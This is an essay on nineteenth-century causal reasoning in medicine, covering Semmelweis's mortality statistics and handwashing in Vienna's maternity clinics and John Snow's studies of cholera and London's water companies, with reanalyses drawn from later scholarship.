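Readers were more interested in Gordon's cure, heavy bleeding early in the illness, than in his claim that the disease was contagious. When a Philadelphia publisher reissued his treatise in 1842, a review under the book's title, *The History, Pathology, and Treatment of Puerperal Fever, and Crural Phlebitis*, praised it for its "therapeutics and pathology". Twenty years earlier an Edinburgh doctor had reprinted it during a local quarrel about whether to bleed patients at all. *Puerperal Fever*, a review from 1823, describes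 the quarrel. Doctors who did notice the claim about contagion were unsure what to do with it. *Dr. Ramsbotham on Puerperal Fever* reports that the surgeon William Hey was not certain the disease was infectious but thought it right to act as if it were. Another reviewer pointed out in *Essays on the Puerperal Fever, and Other Diseases Peculiar to Women* that if Gordon was right, a conscientious doctor with one case could keep working only by knowingly risking the lives of his other patients.

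In *The Contagiousness of Puerperal Fever* (1843), Oliver Wendell Holmes, a young physician in Boston, collected other doctors' reports of long runs of cases in one practice while neighbouring practices had few or none. He called such a run a "private pestilence". He did not claim to have discovered anything. His rules were stricter than Gordon's. A doctor who attended births should take no active part in autopsies on women who had died of the fever. If he had been present at one, he should wash thoroughly, change all his clothes and wait at least a day before his next delivery. After two cases close together, he should give up midwifery for at least a month. Holmes later wrote to the Boston doctor James Chadwick that he thought he had settled the question "for good and all".

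The obstetrician Charles Meigs, who had edited the Philadelphia reissue of Gordon, preferred to attribute runs of childbed fever cases to accident or Providence. In 1855 another Philadelphia doctor, Morris, still called the matter a "much mooted question" in *On the Contagion of Puerperal Fever*. He suggested that everyone with cases should contribute them, much as Jurin's correspondents had done for smallpox inoculation.

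Chance was a poor explanation for a run of cases in one doctor's practice. Suppose that one birth in a hundred leads to childbed fever and that a doctor attends thirty births in a month. The probability of five or more cases by chance is about one in 86,000, and Holmes had many longer runs. But a doctor's patients also tend to live near one another and have similar incomes, so a local miasma could produce a run too. To rule this out, Gordon and Holmes needed to compare two groups of women who lived in the same place and differed only in who attended them, but neither had many such women to compare. Their opponents could also point to attendants who had gone from a sick woman to a healthy one without harming her, though this showed only that such contact did not always cause the fever.

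### Two clinics in one hospital

The free maternity hospital in Vienna had two clinics. From October 1840, an imperial decree assigned all the male medical students to the first and all the student midwives to the second. Officially, women could not choose between the clinics. The first admitted everyone who arrived from 4 p.m. on Monday to 4 p.m. on Tuesday, and the second admitted those who arrived in the next 24 hours. They continued to alternate daily, except that the first clinic took all admissions for 48 hours from Friday to Sunday. The day on which labour begins has little to do with a woman's health or address, so this schedule created an unintended natural experiment.

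Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor, became assistant to Johann Klein, the professor who ran the first clinic, in July 1846. In *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861), Semmelweis reported that 1,989 of 20,042 mothers (9.9 per cent) died in the first clinic between 1841 and 1846, compared with 691 of 17,791 (3.9 per cent) in the second. Earlier, when both kinds of student worked in both clinics, the death rates had not differed consistently.

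Many doctors blamed epidemics of the fever on conditions of the air, the earth and the heavens. Semmelweis answered that the two clinics shared the same air. Scholl (2012), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, points out that this was not decisive, because Eduard Lumpe, who had worked at the hospital, had already proposed that the general influence combined with a local miasma, which could be worse in one clinic than in the other. So Semmelweis also compared the same month in different years, and found that mortality in every month was high in some years and low in others. In January, for example, it was 20.84 per cent in 1842 and 3.21 per cent in 1847.

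Season did matter, though. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, reanalysed the data and found that mortality was about twice as high at its mid-December peak as at its summer low. Semmelweis's explanation was that more students were present in winter, and that they did their exercises on corpses before the afternoon ward round in winter but after it in summer, because of the heat.

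Overcrowding, another suspected cause, could not explain why the first clinic was worse than the second. The second was if anything more crowded, because women tried to get into it. Semmelweis also used ten tables to show that the first clinic's death rate did not rise and fall with its number of births. In 24 of 76 months, the clinic had fewer births than in its busiest month but a higher death rate. Stang and colleagues think he was wrong to dismiss crowding altogether, since busier months did have higher mortality in the periods with the most complete records.

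The hospital had meanwhile tried whitewashing the walls, changing the bed linen more often, fumigating, and exchanging the wards of the two clinics. Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg obstetrician who visited Semmelweis in May 1847, reports in *Prophylactic measures employed at the Vienna General Hospital* (1849) that the deaths followed the first clinic into its new rooms. This is good evidence against a miasma that belonged to the building, because the deaths moved with the staff.

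Several other explanations also failed. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) describes two of the tests. One theory was that the priest terrified the women when he walked through the first clinic ringing a bell on his way to the dying. Semmelweis asked him to take another route without the bell, and mortality did not change. Another theory was that male students examined women too roughly. After the clinic halved the number of students, mortality fell at once, but three months later the difference had disappeared. Semmelweis also had women in the first clinic give birth on their sides, simply because the second clinic did it that way.

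Semmelweis still could not explain several facts. In the first clinic, women with a long first stage of labour almost always fell ill, while in the second clinic a long first stage was harmless. Women who gave birth prematurely, or in the street on the way to the hospital, rarely caught the fever.

### Kolletschka's death and the chlorine washing

In March 1847 Semmelweis returned from a holiday in Venice and learned that his colleague Jakob Kolletschka, the professor of forensic medicine, had died. A student had pricked Kolletschka's finger with a knife during an autopsy. The infection spread from his arm, and the post-mortem showed inflammation of the veins, the lymph vessels and the membranes around the lungs, heart, abdomen and brain. Semmelweis had seen the same damage in hundreds of dead mothers and in their babies.

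Semmelweis argued that if Kolletschka and the mothers had the same disease, it must have had the same cause. Matter from a corpse had entered Kolletschka's blood on a knife. The mothers had no knife wounds, but doctors and students came to them from the autopsy room with hands that smelled of corpses even after washing with soap. The inference from same disease to same cause is not strictly valid, since different causes can leave similar damage. But the hypothesis explained all his odd facts at once. By his estimate, a woman in the first clinic whose first stage of labour lasted three days went through at least thirty internal examinations. Students rarely examined a woman who had delivered in the street or was delivering early, and the midwives did not attend autopsies.

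Semmelweis made this inference alone, but he relied heavily on other people's work. The hospital had counted births and deaths since 1784. Carl von Rokitansky and other Viennese anatomists had taught him what to look for in a dead body. They had also made dissection routine, which exposed the mothers to the danger.

From mid-May 1847, Semmelweis made everyone wash in a chlorine solution before entering the labour room. Stang and colleagues recalculated the first clinic's figures from the monthly data.

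| Period | Deaths | Women | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 2,117 | 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | 75 | 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 57 | 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 (washing began mid-month) | 36 | 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | 122 | 6,189 | 2.0% |

This clinic handled about 265 women a month, so small numbers were not the obstacle they would have been for a midwife working alone.

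The second row of the table seems to count against Semmelweis, because mortality fell by more than half before anyone washed in chlorine. Something else could evidently lower it. Washing also began just after April, when mortality had been so high that some improvement was likely anyway. Semmelweis answered that the staff had changed. On 20 October 1846 his predecessor, Franz Breit, had taken back the assistant's post, and Breit and his students seldom went to autopsies. Semmelweis returned to the post and to the dissecting room on 20 March 1847, and mortality rose sharply in April.

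Stang and colleagues compare this to a method doctors now use to check suspected side effects. They stop the drug to see whether the symptom goes away, then give it again to see whether the symptom returns. The comparison depends on Breit really having avoided autopsies, and the source for that is Semmelweis, who wrote it down after he had formed his theory. But Semmelweis had no selfish reason to invent it, because, if true, it meant he had caused many of the deaths himself. He wrote that "only God knows" how many patients he had sent to an early grave.

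In the autumn of 1847 mortality rose again, to between 4 and 4.6 per cent a month. Semmelweis blamed the September deaths on careless students. According to Wieger, the clinic recorded on a chart which student or midwife attended each birth, traced the negligent ones and dismissed some of them. In October the examiners began each day's round with a woman who had a discharging cancer of the uterus. They washed only with soap between patients, and eleven of the twelve women then in labour died. After that Semmelweis required chlorine washing between patients as well. In November a woman with a festering knee lay on the ward. Her genitals were healthy, so Semmelweis concluded that the air had carried decaying matter from her knee to the other women, and from then on he isolated such patients.

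Semmelweis's explanation for the October deaths gave him a new rule, washing between patients, which could fail. That made it better than the excuses the contingent contagionists had for every outbreak, although a sceptic could complain that he too had an excuse for every relapse. In 1848, the first full year of washing between patients, 45 of 3,556 women died in the first clinic, or 1.27 per cent, and nobody died in March or August. His account of the festering knee is much weaker, because he relied on the smell in the room, and hands or linen could have carried the infection just as well.

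### Missing deaths and unequal patients

The first clinic's statistics also left out some deaths. When mortality was very high, the clinic sent sick women to other wards of the general hospital and did not count those who died there. Semmelweis estimated that in May 1841 it transferred 60 to 80 of the 255 women it had admitted. The second clinic transferred only a few patients, so the true gap in mortality between the clinics before 1847 was larger than the figures show.

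According to Semmelweis, the mass transfers stopped in June 1847. If they had continued, hidden deaths on other wards could have made washing look effective. Stang and colleagues calculated that another 360 women would have had to die on other wards in 1848 to bring mortality up to its 1846 level, eight times as many as the clinic reported. They consider this unrealistic, and it is hard to see how Klein, who had every reason to look for such deaths, could have missed so many.

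Confounding is a bigger problem. Women in Vienna knew the first clinic's reputation and tried to arrive on the second clinic's days. Healthy women with time to spare could presumably do this more easily than sick or exhausted ones, and Semmelweis thought the first clinic's patients were in worse health. Lynøe and colleagues are therefore too generous in calling the arrangement almost a randomised controlled trial. Nobody recorded the women's health on arrival, so we can't correct for the difference now.

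Frailer patients in the first clinic probably don't explain much of the gap. By 1848 the two clinics had almost the same mortality. If frailty had been the main cause, much of the gap should have remained, because women can hardly have forgotten the first clinic's reputation in a year. The deaths of newborns followed a similar course. Before the washing, 7.6 per cent of babies died in the first clinic and 3.8 per cent in the second. In 1848 the figures were 4.2 and 3.2 per cent. Newborns don't feel fear or offended modesty, so this also counts against theories that blamed those feelings in the mothers.

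### The rabbits

In 1849 Semmelweis and Georg Maria Lautner, Rokitansky's assistant, tried to produce childbed fever in rabbits. Lautner's arrest after the riots of October 1848 had delayed the work. The two men put pus and other infected fluids into the uteruses of nine rabbits that had recently given birth. Seven showed changes like those in women who had died of the disease.

The experiments were not very careful. As far as Scholl can tell, there were no control animals. Semmelweis used different fluids without any system, and switched from a brush to a syringe partway through to avoid wounding the uterus. He also used far more material than a doctor could carry on a fingertip. His opponent Friedrich Wilhelm Scanzoni said it was trivial that such crude treatment made rabbits ill. Wieger, who was convinced Semmelweis was right, also tried to infect rabbits but could not. In 1850 the physiologist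 Ernst Brücke repeated the work with ambiguous results and advised going back to the clinic for evidence.

Semmelweis explained such failures by saying that decaying matter was necessary but not sufficient to cause the fever, so some animals could escape it. This was correct, but it meant that negative results were only weak evidence against his theory, and he could not say what determined whether a particular rabbit fell ill.

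### Why most doctors were not persuaded

*What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) shows that doctors there kept washing their hands after Semmelweis left, contrary to the popular story that they were too proud to do so. Carl Braun, who replaced Semmelweis in March 1849 and argued against him for years, claimed to have kept up the chlorine washing strictly and even to have extended it to the second clinic. The death rate supports him. From April 1849 to December 1853 the first clinic had about 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's rate, whereas a return to the 1846 rate would have meant about 2,208 more. An earlier analysis, *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on* (2008), had linked rising mortality to the end of handwashing after Semmelweis's departure, but Jadraque and Carter think it relied on a selection of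 months that Semmelweis had made for another purpose. Mortality did reach 9.1 per cent in 1854, just after their figures end, and it is unclear whether the washing had lapsed by then.

Braun rejected the claim that the fever had only one cause. His textbook listed thirty, with "cadaverous infection" at number 28, although he gave that one nearly a third of the discussion. *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory* (Carter, 1985) quotes Semmelweis as writing that "in every case, without a single exception, I assume only one cause". He thought this was decaying animal matter, which sometimes formed inside the woman's own body, and by 1861 he had built it into his definition of the disease. Most doctors defined diseases by their symptoms or by the damage they left, and a fever defined that way could easily have many causes. One critic called Semmelweis's definition a verbal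 trick. The critic had a point, because if nothing counts as childbed fever unless decaying matter caused it, no case can refute the theory.

Doctors had other reasons for doubt. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, objected that the tiny amount of matter under a fingernail could not kill anybody. The objection is sensible for an ordinary poison, but this agent is alive and multiplies in the body, which Semmelweis never proposed. It also did not help that accepting his theory meant accepting that doctors had killed thousands of women, or that the younger professors who backed him were using his results in a power struggle with Klein.

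Lynøe and colleagues think the main problem was "eminence", meaning that people deferred to senior doctors rather than to the evidence. They add that Semmelweis's supporters made matters worse by publishing too early. The dermatologist Ferdinand von Hebra announced the discovery in an editorial in December 1847, when the figures still included the bad autumn and the theory still covered only matter from corpses. On their account, the fall in the death rate that year looked small enough to be natural variation. A misprint that gave 912 births for February instead of 312 made the fall look even smaller, by lowering the apparent death rate for the first five months from 7.8 to 5.6 per cent.

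Part of this does not fit the documents. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, report that Hebra's editorial claimed a fall in mortality from 18 to 2.45 per cent, which is impressive. Hebra got the first number by averaging only April and May 1847 and ignoring the three months before them, when mortality was lower. Kadar and Croft also say that the editorial already mentioned sources of infection other than corpses. And Lynøe and colleagues cite the misprint from Semmelweis's book of 1861, so it is not clear how it could have misled anyone in 1848. Lynøe and colleagues are more convincing when they suggest that Semmelweis should have treated the washing as a "black box" and argued only that it worked, since Braun accepted the practice while remaining a determined opponent of the theory.

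In 1849 Wieger published the first clinic's yearly death rates, including the fall to 1.27 per cent in 1848. An 1850 editorial in a Paris medical journal accepted the figures but denied that they proved anything about washing, asking, "Who is not familiar with the singular and capricious fluctuations of epidemics?" Mortality had fallen after the washing began, but it might have fallen for some other reason. Kadar and Croft consider this the most important objection, and Klein raised it too. Even a sympathetic visitor from Kiel wrote in 1849 that one could say *post hoc* (after this) but not with certainty *propter hoc* (because of this).

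### How well did Semmelweis reason?

Philosophers have used the case as a model of scientific reasoning since Carl Hempel's textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966). Hempel presented it as a simple illustration of the hypothetico-deductive method, in which a scientist works out what a hypothesis predicts and then tests the prediction. Silencing the priest's bell did not reduce the fever, so the hypothesis that the bell caused it was false. The hypothesis that matter from corpses caused the fever predicted that destroying the matter would reduce it, and it did.

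Testing a hypothesis by its predictions can refute it, unless someone rescues it with an extra assumption as Lumpe did, but can't prove it, because another hypothesis might predict the same thing. Peter Lipton, another philosopher, therefore described Semmelweis as choosing the hypothesis that would best explain the contrast between the clinics, and between the months before and after hand washing began.

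Scholl thinks both accounts ignore much of what Semmelweis did. Editors had cut most of his tables as redundant, but Scholl shows that the tables make sense as applications of Mill's methods. Comparing the same month across years uses the method of agreement, the ten tables on crowding use concomitant variation, and the washing uses the method of difference.

But the method of difference, strictly applied, shows only that washing in chlorine prevents the fever, not that corpses cause it. Scholl gives the example of a chlorine solution that cures childbed fever in small doses, so that doctors with traces of it on their hands would save patients whether or not they had touched a corpse. In Scholl's view, the rabbit experiments were meant to close this gap by showing that the mechanism could work, and Semmelweis's ally Josef Skoda thought that if they succeeded, the rest of the evidence would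 matter less. Kadar and Croft say instead that Semmelweis used the experiments to answer the *post hoc* objection, by showing that decaying matter could be enough to cause the disease under the right conditions. The experiments could easily have served both purposes.

Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, argues that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner that all these philosophers take him for, so there is no puzzle about why people rejected his views for so long. Kadar and Croft report her as arguing that he put forward three successive versions of his theory, and that before the third he had twice insisted, without success, that he had found the only cause. They answer that he never published the first two versions. He recognised sources other than corpses within months, and Wieger's 1849 article already described a midwife who infected many women with one badly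 cleaned sponge.

That seems to be a good answer about the history of the theory, but it doesn't show that Semmelweis reasoned well, and his record there is mixed. He noticed that the transfers biased his own figures, and he knew that the two clinics' patients differed in health. But he also took the lack of a steady relation between crowding and deaths as proof that crowding was harmless. He wrote that the first clinic's mortality was below the second's in the last seven months of 1847, but his own figures put it at 3 per cent for those months, against about 1 per cent in the second clinic over the whole year. His evidence that doctors' hands caused most of the deaths in the first clinic was much better than his evidence that decaying matter caused every case of childbed fever.

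### Could something else have caused the fall?

The Paris editorial was right that washing need not have caused the fall in deaths that followed it. Luck is not a serious alternative, because even in its best year between 1841 and 1846 the first clinic had a death rate of 6.9 per cent. But an epidemic can fade for reasons unrelated to washing. Semmelweis often pointed out that before 1823, when routine dissection began, mortality in the hospital had usually been below 1 per cent. A critic could reply that the hospital had therefore had long healthy periods without any chlorine.

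The obvious check is the second clinic, which had the same city, seasons and epidemics but no chlorine washing in these years.

| | 1841–1846 | 1848 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 9.92% | 1.27% | 8.7 points |
| Second clinic | 3.88% | 1.34% | 2.5 points |

Mortality fell in the second clinic too, by about two-thirds, so the critics were partly right, and something besides the washing was reducing deaths in the hospital. If mortality in the first clinic had fallen only in the same proportion, about 121 of its patients would have died in 1848. If it had fallen by the same number of percentage points, about 262 would have died. In fact, 45 died. So the washing, or something else that changed only in the first clinic, saved between about 76 and 217 women that year.

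The Paris editor could not have made this calculation. Wieger's table covered only the first clinic. For the second, he gave figures for only one year, when he claimed it lost 32 women and the first lost 600, but his own table shows no year with more than 521 deaths. The editor's doubt was reasonable given the evidence he had. The figures that would have removed much of his doubt were in Vienna, and Semmelweis did not publish his full account until 1861.

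The comparison does not rule out that something else changed in the first clinic alone in mid-1847. Semmelweis said that nothing did, but he was not a neutral witness. A better test would have been to see whether deaths rose and fell with dissection, month by month and assistant by assistant, over many years. Skoda proposed a commission to do this. It was to tabulate births and deaths by month, list the assistants and students in order of service, and use Rokitansky's autopsy reports and the memories of people who had been there to establish who was dissecting and when. Its findings could have confirmed or refuted what Semmelweis said about Breit. The commission was also to look at the women who had delivered in the street, whom Semmelweis had never counted separately. Klein protested, the ministry intervened, and the commission never began work.

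Klein could also have ordered a direct experiment, keeping half his students out of the autopsy room for a few months, with no one using chlorine, and recording which half examined each woman. If a woman's risk depended on which students had examined her, neither the epidemic nor Scholl's imaginary chlorine cure could be the reason. Brücke could have run a similar check on rabbits by giving some infected matter, some the same matter treated with chlorine, and some clean water.

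Results from other cities would have been the best reply to the objection that epidemics come and go unpredictably. If ten hospitals began washing in ten different months and mortality dropped in each soon afterwards, the objection would require ten epidemics to have ended at just the right moment. Hebra's journal twice asked the directors of maternity hospitals for their results, but Kadar and Croft know of no replies. Braun thought Semmelweis was wrong, yet he supplied a small part of this evidence, because mortality stayed low under him for nearly five years.

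All of this was possible in 1848 without a better microscope or any new mathematics. But Semmelweis could have done very little of it alone, because he needed Klein's permission, Rokitansky's records, the ministry's consent and the cooperation of hospital directors in other countries.

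## Cholera and the water supply in London

John Snow, a London doctor who studied cholera at about the same time, had much of the records and official help that Semmelweis had needed to settle his own question. Cholera causes diarrhoea so severe that patients can die of dehydration within hours. Coleman (2022), in *Methodology of Economics*, puts the London deaths at 14,137 in the 1849 epidemic and 10,738 in that of 1853–1854. By 1855 Snow had strong evidence that contaminated drinking water spread the disease. Many experts came to agree that dirty water mattered but rejected his explanation of why.

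### From the symptoms to the water

Snow first treated cholera in 1832, as an apprentice in a mining village. At the time he believed, like most doctors, that it was a disease of the blood and that people caught it by inhaling something the sick gave off. According to *John Snow elevates his ideas to the theoretical level*, an introduction to one of his papers, he began to change his mind in late 1848.

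Snow started from the symptoms. Most epidemic diseases began with fever or other general illness, which doctors took as a sign of poison in the blood, but cholera began in the gut. Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, adds that cholera in its early stages responded to chalk and opium, which seemed to act directly on the gut. Snow inferred that the poison acted on the lining of the gut, so the patient must have swallowed it. He was also sure that cholera could pass from one person to another, so he reasoned that the poison multiplied inside the patient and left in the evacuations. Because it multiplied, the next victim could die after swallowing only a tiny amount of the evacuations.

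Cholera's effect on the gut does not prove that it enters by the mouth, because a poison can affect the gut without being swallowed. Morphine injected into an arm, for example, can make a person vomit. But the hypothesis that people swallowed the poison explained who caught cholera. In *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856), Snow describes poor families who cooked, ate and slept in one room with a patient. The evacuations had little colour or smell, so people got them on their hands and then on their food without noticing. Visitors who came to see the patient or attend the funeral often fell ill. Doctors breathed the same air but escaped the disease, and they washed their hands and ate nothing there. Coal miners spent eight or nine hours underground without privies and ate with unwashed hands, and mining districts suffered badly in every epidemic.

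Snow also suspected water, because dirty hands could not easily explain how cholera spread through a whole town. By his own account he waited for confirmation before publishing, and it came from two local outbreaks in July 1849. One was in a row of 17 houses called Albion Terrace, where cesspools and drains had apparently leaked into the shared water supply. Snow found bits of undigested food in a sample from one of the tanks. Before the end of the year he also had evidence from towns that had changed their water between the epidemics of 1832 and 1849. Exeter almost escaped the second epidemic after switching to cleaner water. Hull, whose new supply was dirtier than the old one, suffered severely.

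William Budd, a doctor in Bristol, reasoned much as Snow did and published nearly the same conclusion 29 days after him. Budd also announced that he and his colleagues had found the agent of cholera, a fungus, in patients' stools. Other researchers soon discredited this claim. Eyler thinks this convinced Snow that he could persuade people only by studying who fell ill and who didn't.

### Broad Street

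At the end of August 1854, cholera broke out around Broad Street in Soho. Snow counted more than 500 fatal attacks in ten days within 250 yards of one street corner (quoted in Frerichs 2007, *The Ghost Map*). He suspected the public pump and found that most of the dead had drunk from it, or probably had.

Snow's best evidence came from people who breathed the air around Broad Street but did not drink its water, or the reverse. A workhouse and a brewery close to the Broad Street pump had separate wells and far fewer deaths. A widow in Hampstead, where there was no other cholera, had water from the pump brought to her and died. A doctor named Fraser, who was working for the Board of Health, told Snow about her. The Board's scientific committee later rejected Snow's conclusion.

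The most famous part of the story is weaker evidence. The outbreak ended after Snow persuaded the local authorities to take the handle off the pump, but Jimenez and colleagues point out that it was already in decline when the handle came off. The fall in deaths therefore proves nothing about the water. Edmund Parkes, a doctor who reviewed Snow's book, objected that London had so many wells that almost any outbreak would have had one near its centre.

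The parish held its own inquiry, and Snow sat on the committee. *A Rivalry of Foulness*, by Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, describes how the committee traced the probable first case, a five-month-old baby at 40 Broad Street. Someone had rinsed the baby's nappies over a cesspool inches from the decayed lining of the well. Snow had missed the case because the register gave the cause of death as diarrhoea. *Supplementary Documents*, a list of papers in an online Snow archive, credits the clergyman Henry Whitehead with discovering the baby's case and Jehoshaphat York with discovering the leak into the well. Whitehead's opinion of Snow's theory changed as he investigated. He also compared residents who drank from the pump with those who didn't, which Snow had not done systematically.

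The cesspool had been leaking into the well for months while hundreds of people drank from it, and only a few scattered cases had occurred nearby. Then someone in the house caught cholera, and within two or three days more than 500 people were ill. Snow saw that if ordinary filth in the water had been enough to cause cholera, the outbreak should have begun much earlier.

### Two water companies

Two companies, the Southwark and Vauxhall Company and the Lambeth Company, sold water south of the Thames. In 1849 both drew it from the river in central London, where the sewers emptied. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of the city's sewage. Southwark and Vauxhall had not moved its intake when cholera returned in 1854.

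The companies had once competed street by street. In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), Snow explains that both companies' pipes ran down the same streets and into nearly all the courts. A house often had a different supplier from the houses on either side, and each company served rich and poor. About 300,000 people lived in this mixed area, and Snow described a grand experiment in which they were divided into two groups "without their choice, and, in most cases, without their ...".

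An owner or occupier had originally chosen each house's water company, so the division was not strictly random. But they had chosen when both companies' water was foul, so nobody could have picked Lambeth to avoid cholera. The women of Vienna, by contrast, knew which clinic was dangerous and tried to avoid it. Lambeth's customers could still have differed in other ways. For example, landlords who chose Lambeth might have kept better houses. Snow said the two companies' customers did not differ, but he gave no figures to support this.

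To use the experiment, Snow had to find out which company supplied each house where someone had died. Tenants often didn't know, since the landlord paid the bill. Snow found that Southwark and Vauxhall water had 37.9 grains of salt per gallon and Lambeth water had 0.95, so he could tell them apart with a little silver nitrate. Eyler objects that Snow apparently tested only one sample of each at first, and learned later that the river's saltiness varied by a factor of about 20. This seems a small problem, because sea water could not reach Thames Ditton, where Lambeth drew its water, and the weather stayed dry throughout Snow's inquiry. He also checked the test in many houses where he had other proof of the supplier.

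These are his results for the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic:

| Water supply | Houses | Deaths from cholera | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 38 |
| Rest of London | 256,423 | 1,422 | 55 |

Snow printed 37 and 59 in the last two rows, but his own counts give 38 and 55. Houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall had more than eight times the death rate of houses supplied by Lambeth. The ratio was about 14 in the first four weeks of the epidemic and about 5 in the last ten. Snow explained the drop by proposing that the river water started the epidemic and that cholera then spread among Lambeth's customers in all its usual ways.

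Parkes found a serious flaw in the table. It covers all the customers of both companies, including those in large areas that only Southwark and Vauxhall served. Those areas differed in height above the river, income and housing, so the comparison was confounded, and the intermingling of the companies' pipes in other streets did not remove the confounding. Snow knew how many people had died in the mixed streets, but he didn't know how many houses each company supplied there, because he had only the companies' totals from a return to Parliament.

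Snow got the missing numbers in 1856, from a Board of Health report by John Simon, a leading public health official. In the 21 sub-districts where Snow had made his own inquiries, 507 of about 107,000 Southwark and Vauxhall customers had died in the first seven weeks, or 47 per 10,000. Among about 144,000 Lambeth customers, 98 had died, or 7 per 10,000. The population figures leave out streets where nobody died, which makes both rates slightly too high, but Snow thought this hardly affected the comparison. The death rate was still about seven times higher among Southwark and Vauxhall customers, though the two groups mostly lived side by side, so differences between districts explained only a small part of the gap.

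Simon's figures for the epidemic showed a smaller gap between the companies than Snow's. Simon found 125 deaths per 10,000 for Southwark and Vauxhall and 37 for Lambeth, while Snow found 160 and 27. Simon's staff had matched lists of addresses afterwards. Snow replied that houses in these streets had irregular numbers or none, and that people often gave the registrar the wrong one. As most deaths were in Southwark and Vauxhall houses, random mistakes would mostly move deaths from that company to Lambeth. This argument is good but explains only part of the discrepancy. Mismatching about one death in twenty would raise Lambeth's rate from 27 to 37, but it would lower Southwark and Vauxhall's only to about 154, still well above Simon's 125.

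### Comparing 1849 with 1854

Snow also compared the deaths in each sub-district in 1849, when both companies sold foul water, with the deaths in 1854. He printed only the numbers of deaths. Coleman converts them to deaths per 10,000 people:

| Sub-districts | 1849 | 1854 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with Southwark and Vauxhall only | 134.9 | 146.6 | +11.7 |
| 16 with both companies | 130.1 | 84.9 | −45.2 |

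If the Lambeth Company had not moved, mortality in the 16 mixed sub-districts would presumably have changed about as much as it did in the other 12. It would have risen by 11.7, to 141.8. In fact it was 84.9, so the estimated effect of the new water is

−45.2 − 11.7 = −56.9 deaths per 10,000 people.

About 300,000 people lived in the mixed sub-districts, so the cleaner water prevented roughly 1,700 deaths there, even though many houses did not receive it.

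Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it is also the way to compare Vienna's two clinics before and after the chlorine washing. Lasting differences between the two areas, such as in poverty, cancel out because they were there in both years. So do changes that affected both areas equally, such as a milder epidemic. The method fails if something besides the water changed in only one of the areas.

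The effect was also larger where more people had the new water. In the four sub-districts where Lambeth pipes were most common, mortality fell from 138.8 to 47.2. In the other twelve mixed sub-districts it fell only from 127.6 to 95.6. Between 1849 and 1854, deaths rose in two of the mixed sub-districts, from 114 to 165 in Clapham and from 187 to 303 in the first part of Kennington. But in the 1856 figures the Lambeth Company supplied only 22 of 1,128 houses in Clapham and 444 of 3,030 in that part of Kennington. Coleman finds that the simple comparison of 12 sub-districts with 16 is only marginally significant, but that the result becomes highly significant once the analysis allows for how much Lambeth water each place had.

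In 1856 Snow predicted the cholera mortality of 31 sub-districts from their water supply. He assumed that 160 of every 10,000 Southwark and Vauxhall customers and 27 of every 10,000 Lambeth customers would die, regardless of where they lived. For Rotherhithe he predicted 160 deaths per 10,000, and the actual figure was 159. For the first part of Waterloo Road, a very poor area of dirty, narrow streets, he predicted 55 and the actual figure was 42. Other predictions were much too high. He predicted 158 for Clapham, which had 103, and 160 for Putney, which had 17 and where hardly anyone had company water. Snow concluded that water had an "overwhelming influence". This fairly described the broad pattern, although he had taken the two death rates from the same epidemic he was predicting.

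Tom Koch and Kenneth Denike criticized this study in 2006, saying that Snow had made "critical, conceptual mistakes" and arithmetic errors. Coleman (2020), in *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study*, answers that they misread the historical record, altered the original data and misapplied an unsuitable statistical test. When he follows Snow's approach with modern statistical tools, the data strongly support Snow. His second paper, *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'* (2020), reaches the same conclusion. A different test could not remove a sevenfold gap based on 605 deaths, so a critic would have to show that the counts of deaths or customers were badly wrong.

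### Who collected the evidence

Snow planned the inquiry, but he collected only a small share of the evidence. Of the 5,078 cholera deaths in the area in 1854, he looked into 658 himself, or about one in eight. John Joseph Whiting, another medical man, traced the early deaths in the districts that only the Southwark and Vauxhall Company supplied. Local registrars asked about the water supply for the 3,564 deaths of the last ten weeks.

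The registrars did this because William Farr told them to. Farr ran statistics at the General Register Office, which recorded every death in England and Wales. In October 1853 his office asked each water company where its water came from and learned that the Lambeth Company had moved its intake. His table of cholera deaths by water supply, published that November, probably alerted Snow to the opportunity in South London. In 1854 the office let Snow copy the addresses of the dead, and when Farr saw the first results he extended the inquiry to the end of the epidemic. Snow had learned about the intermingled pipes from the published evidence of Mr Quick, the Southwark and Vauxhall Company's engineer.

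A lone inquirer depends on what other people have chosen to record. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* says that before 1853 the official statistics covered only what believers in miasma thought important, such as the height of the land. That is too strong, because Farr had already compared London's water districts in his report on the 1849 epidemic.

Others had also noticed a connection between cholera and water. In 1849 John Sutherland, an inspector for the Board of Health, studied 90 houses around Hope Street in Manchester. There were 25 deaths in the 30 houses that used one pump and none in the other 60. *Cholera in Nashville*, a report from the same year, summarises a letter from a Dr Walton, who found that almost all the cases there were among people who drank from wells and springs rather than piped river water. A woman in the piped district seemed to be an exception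 until Walton learned that she drank spring water, much as the Hampstead widow drank water from Broad Street.

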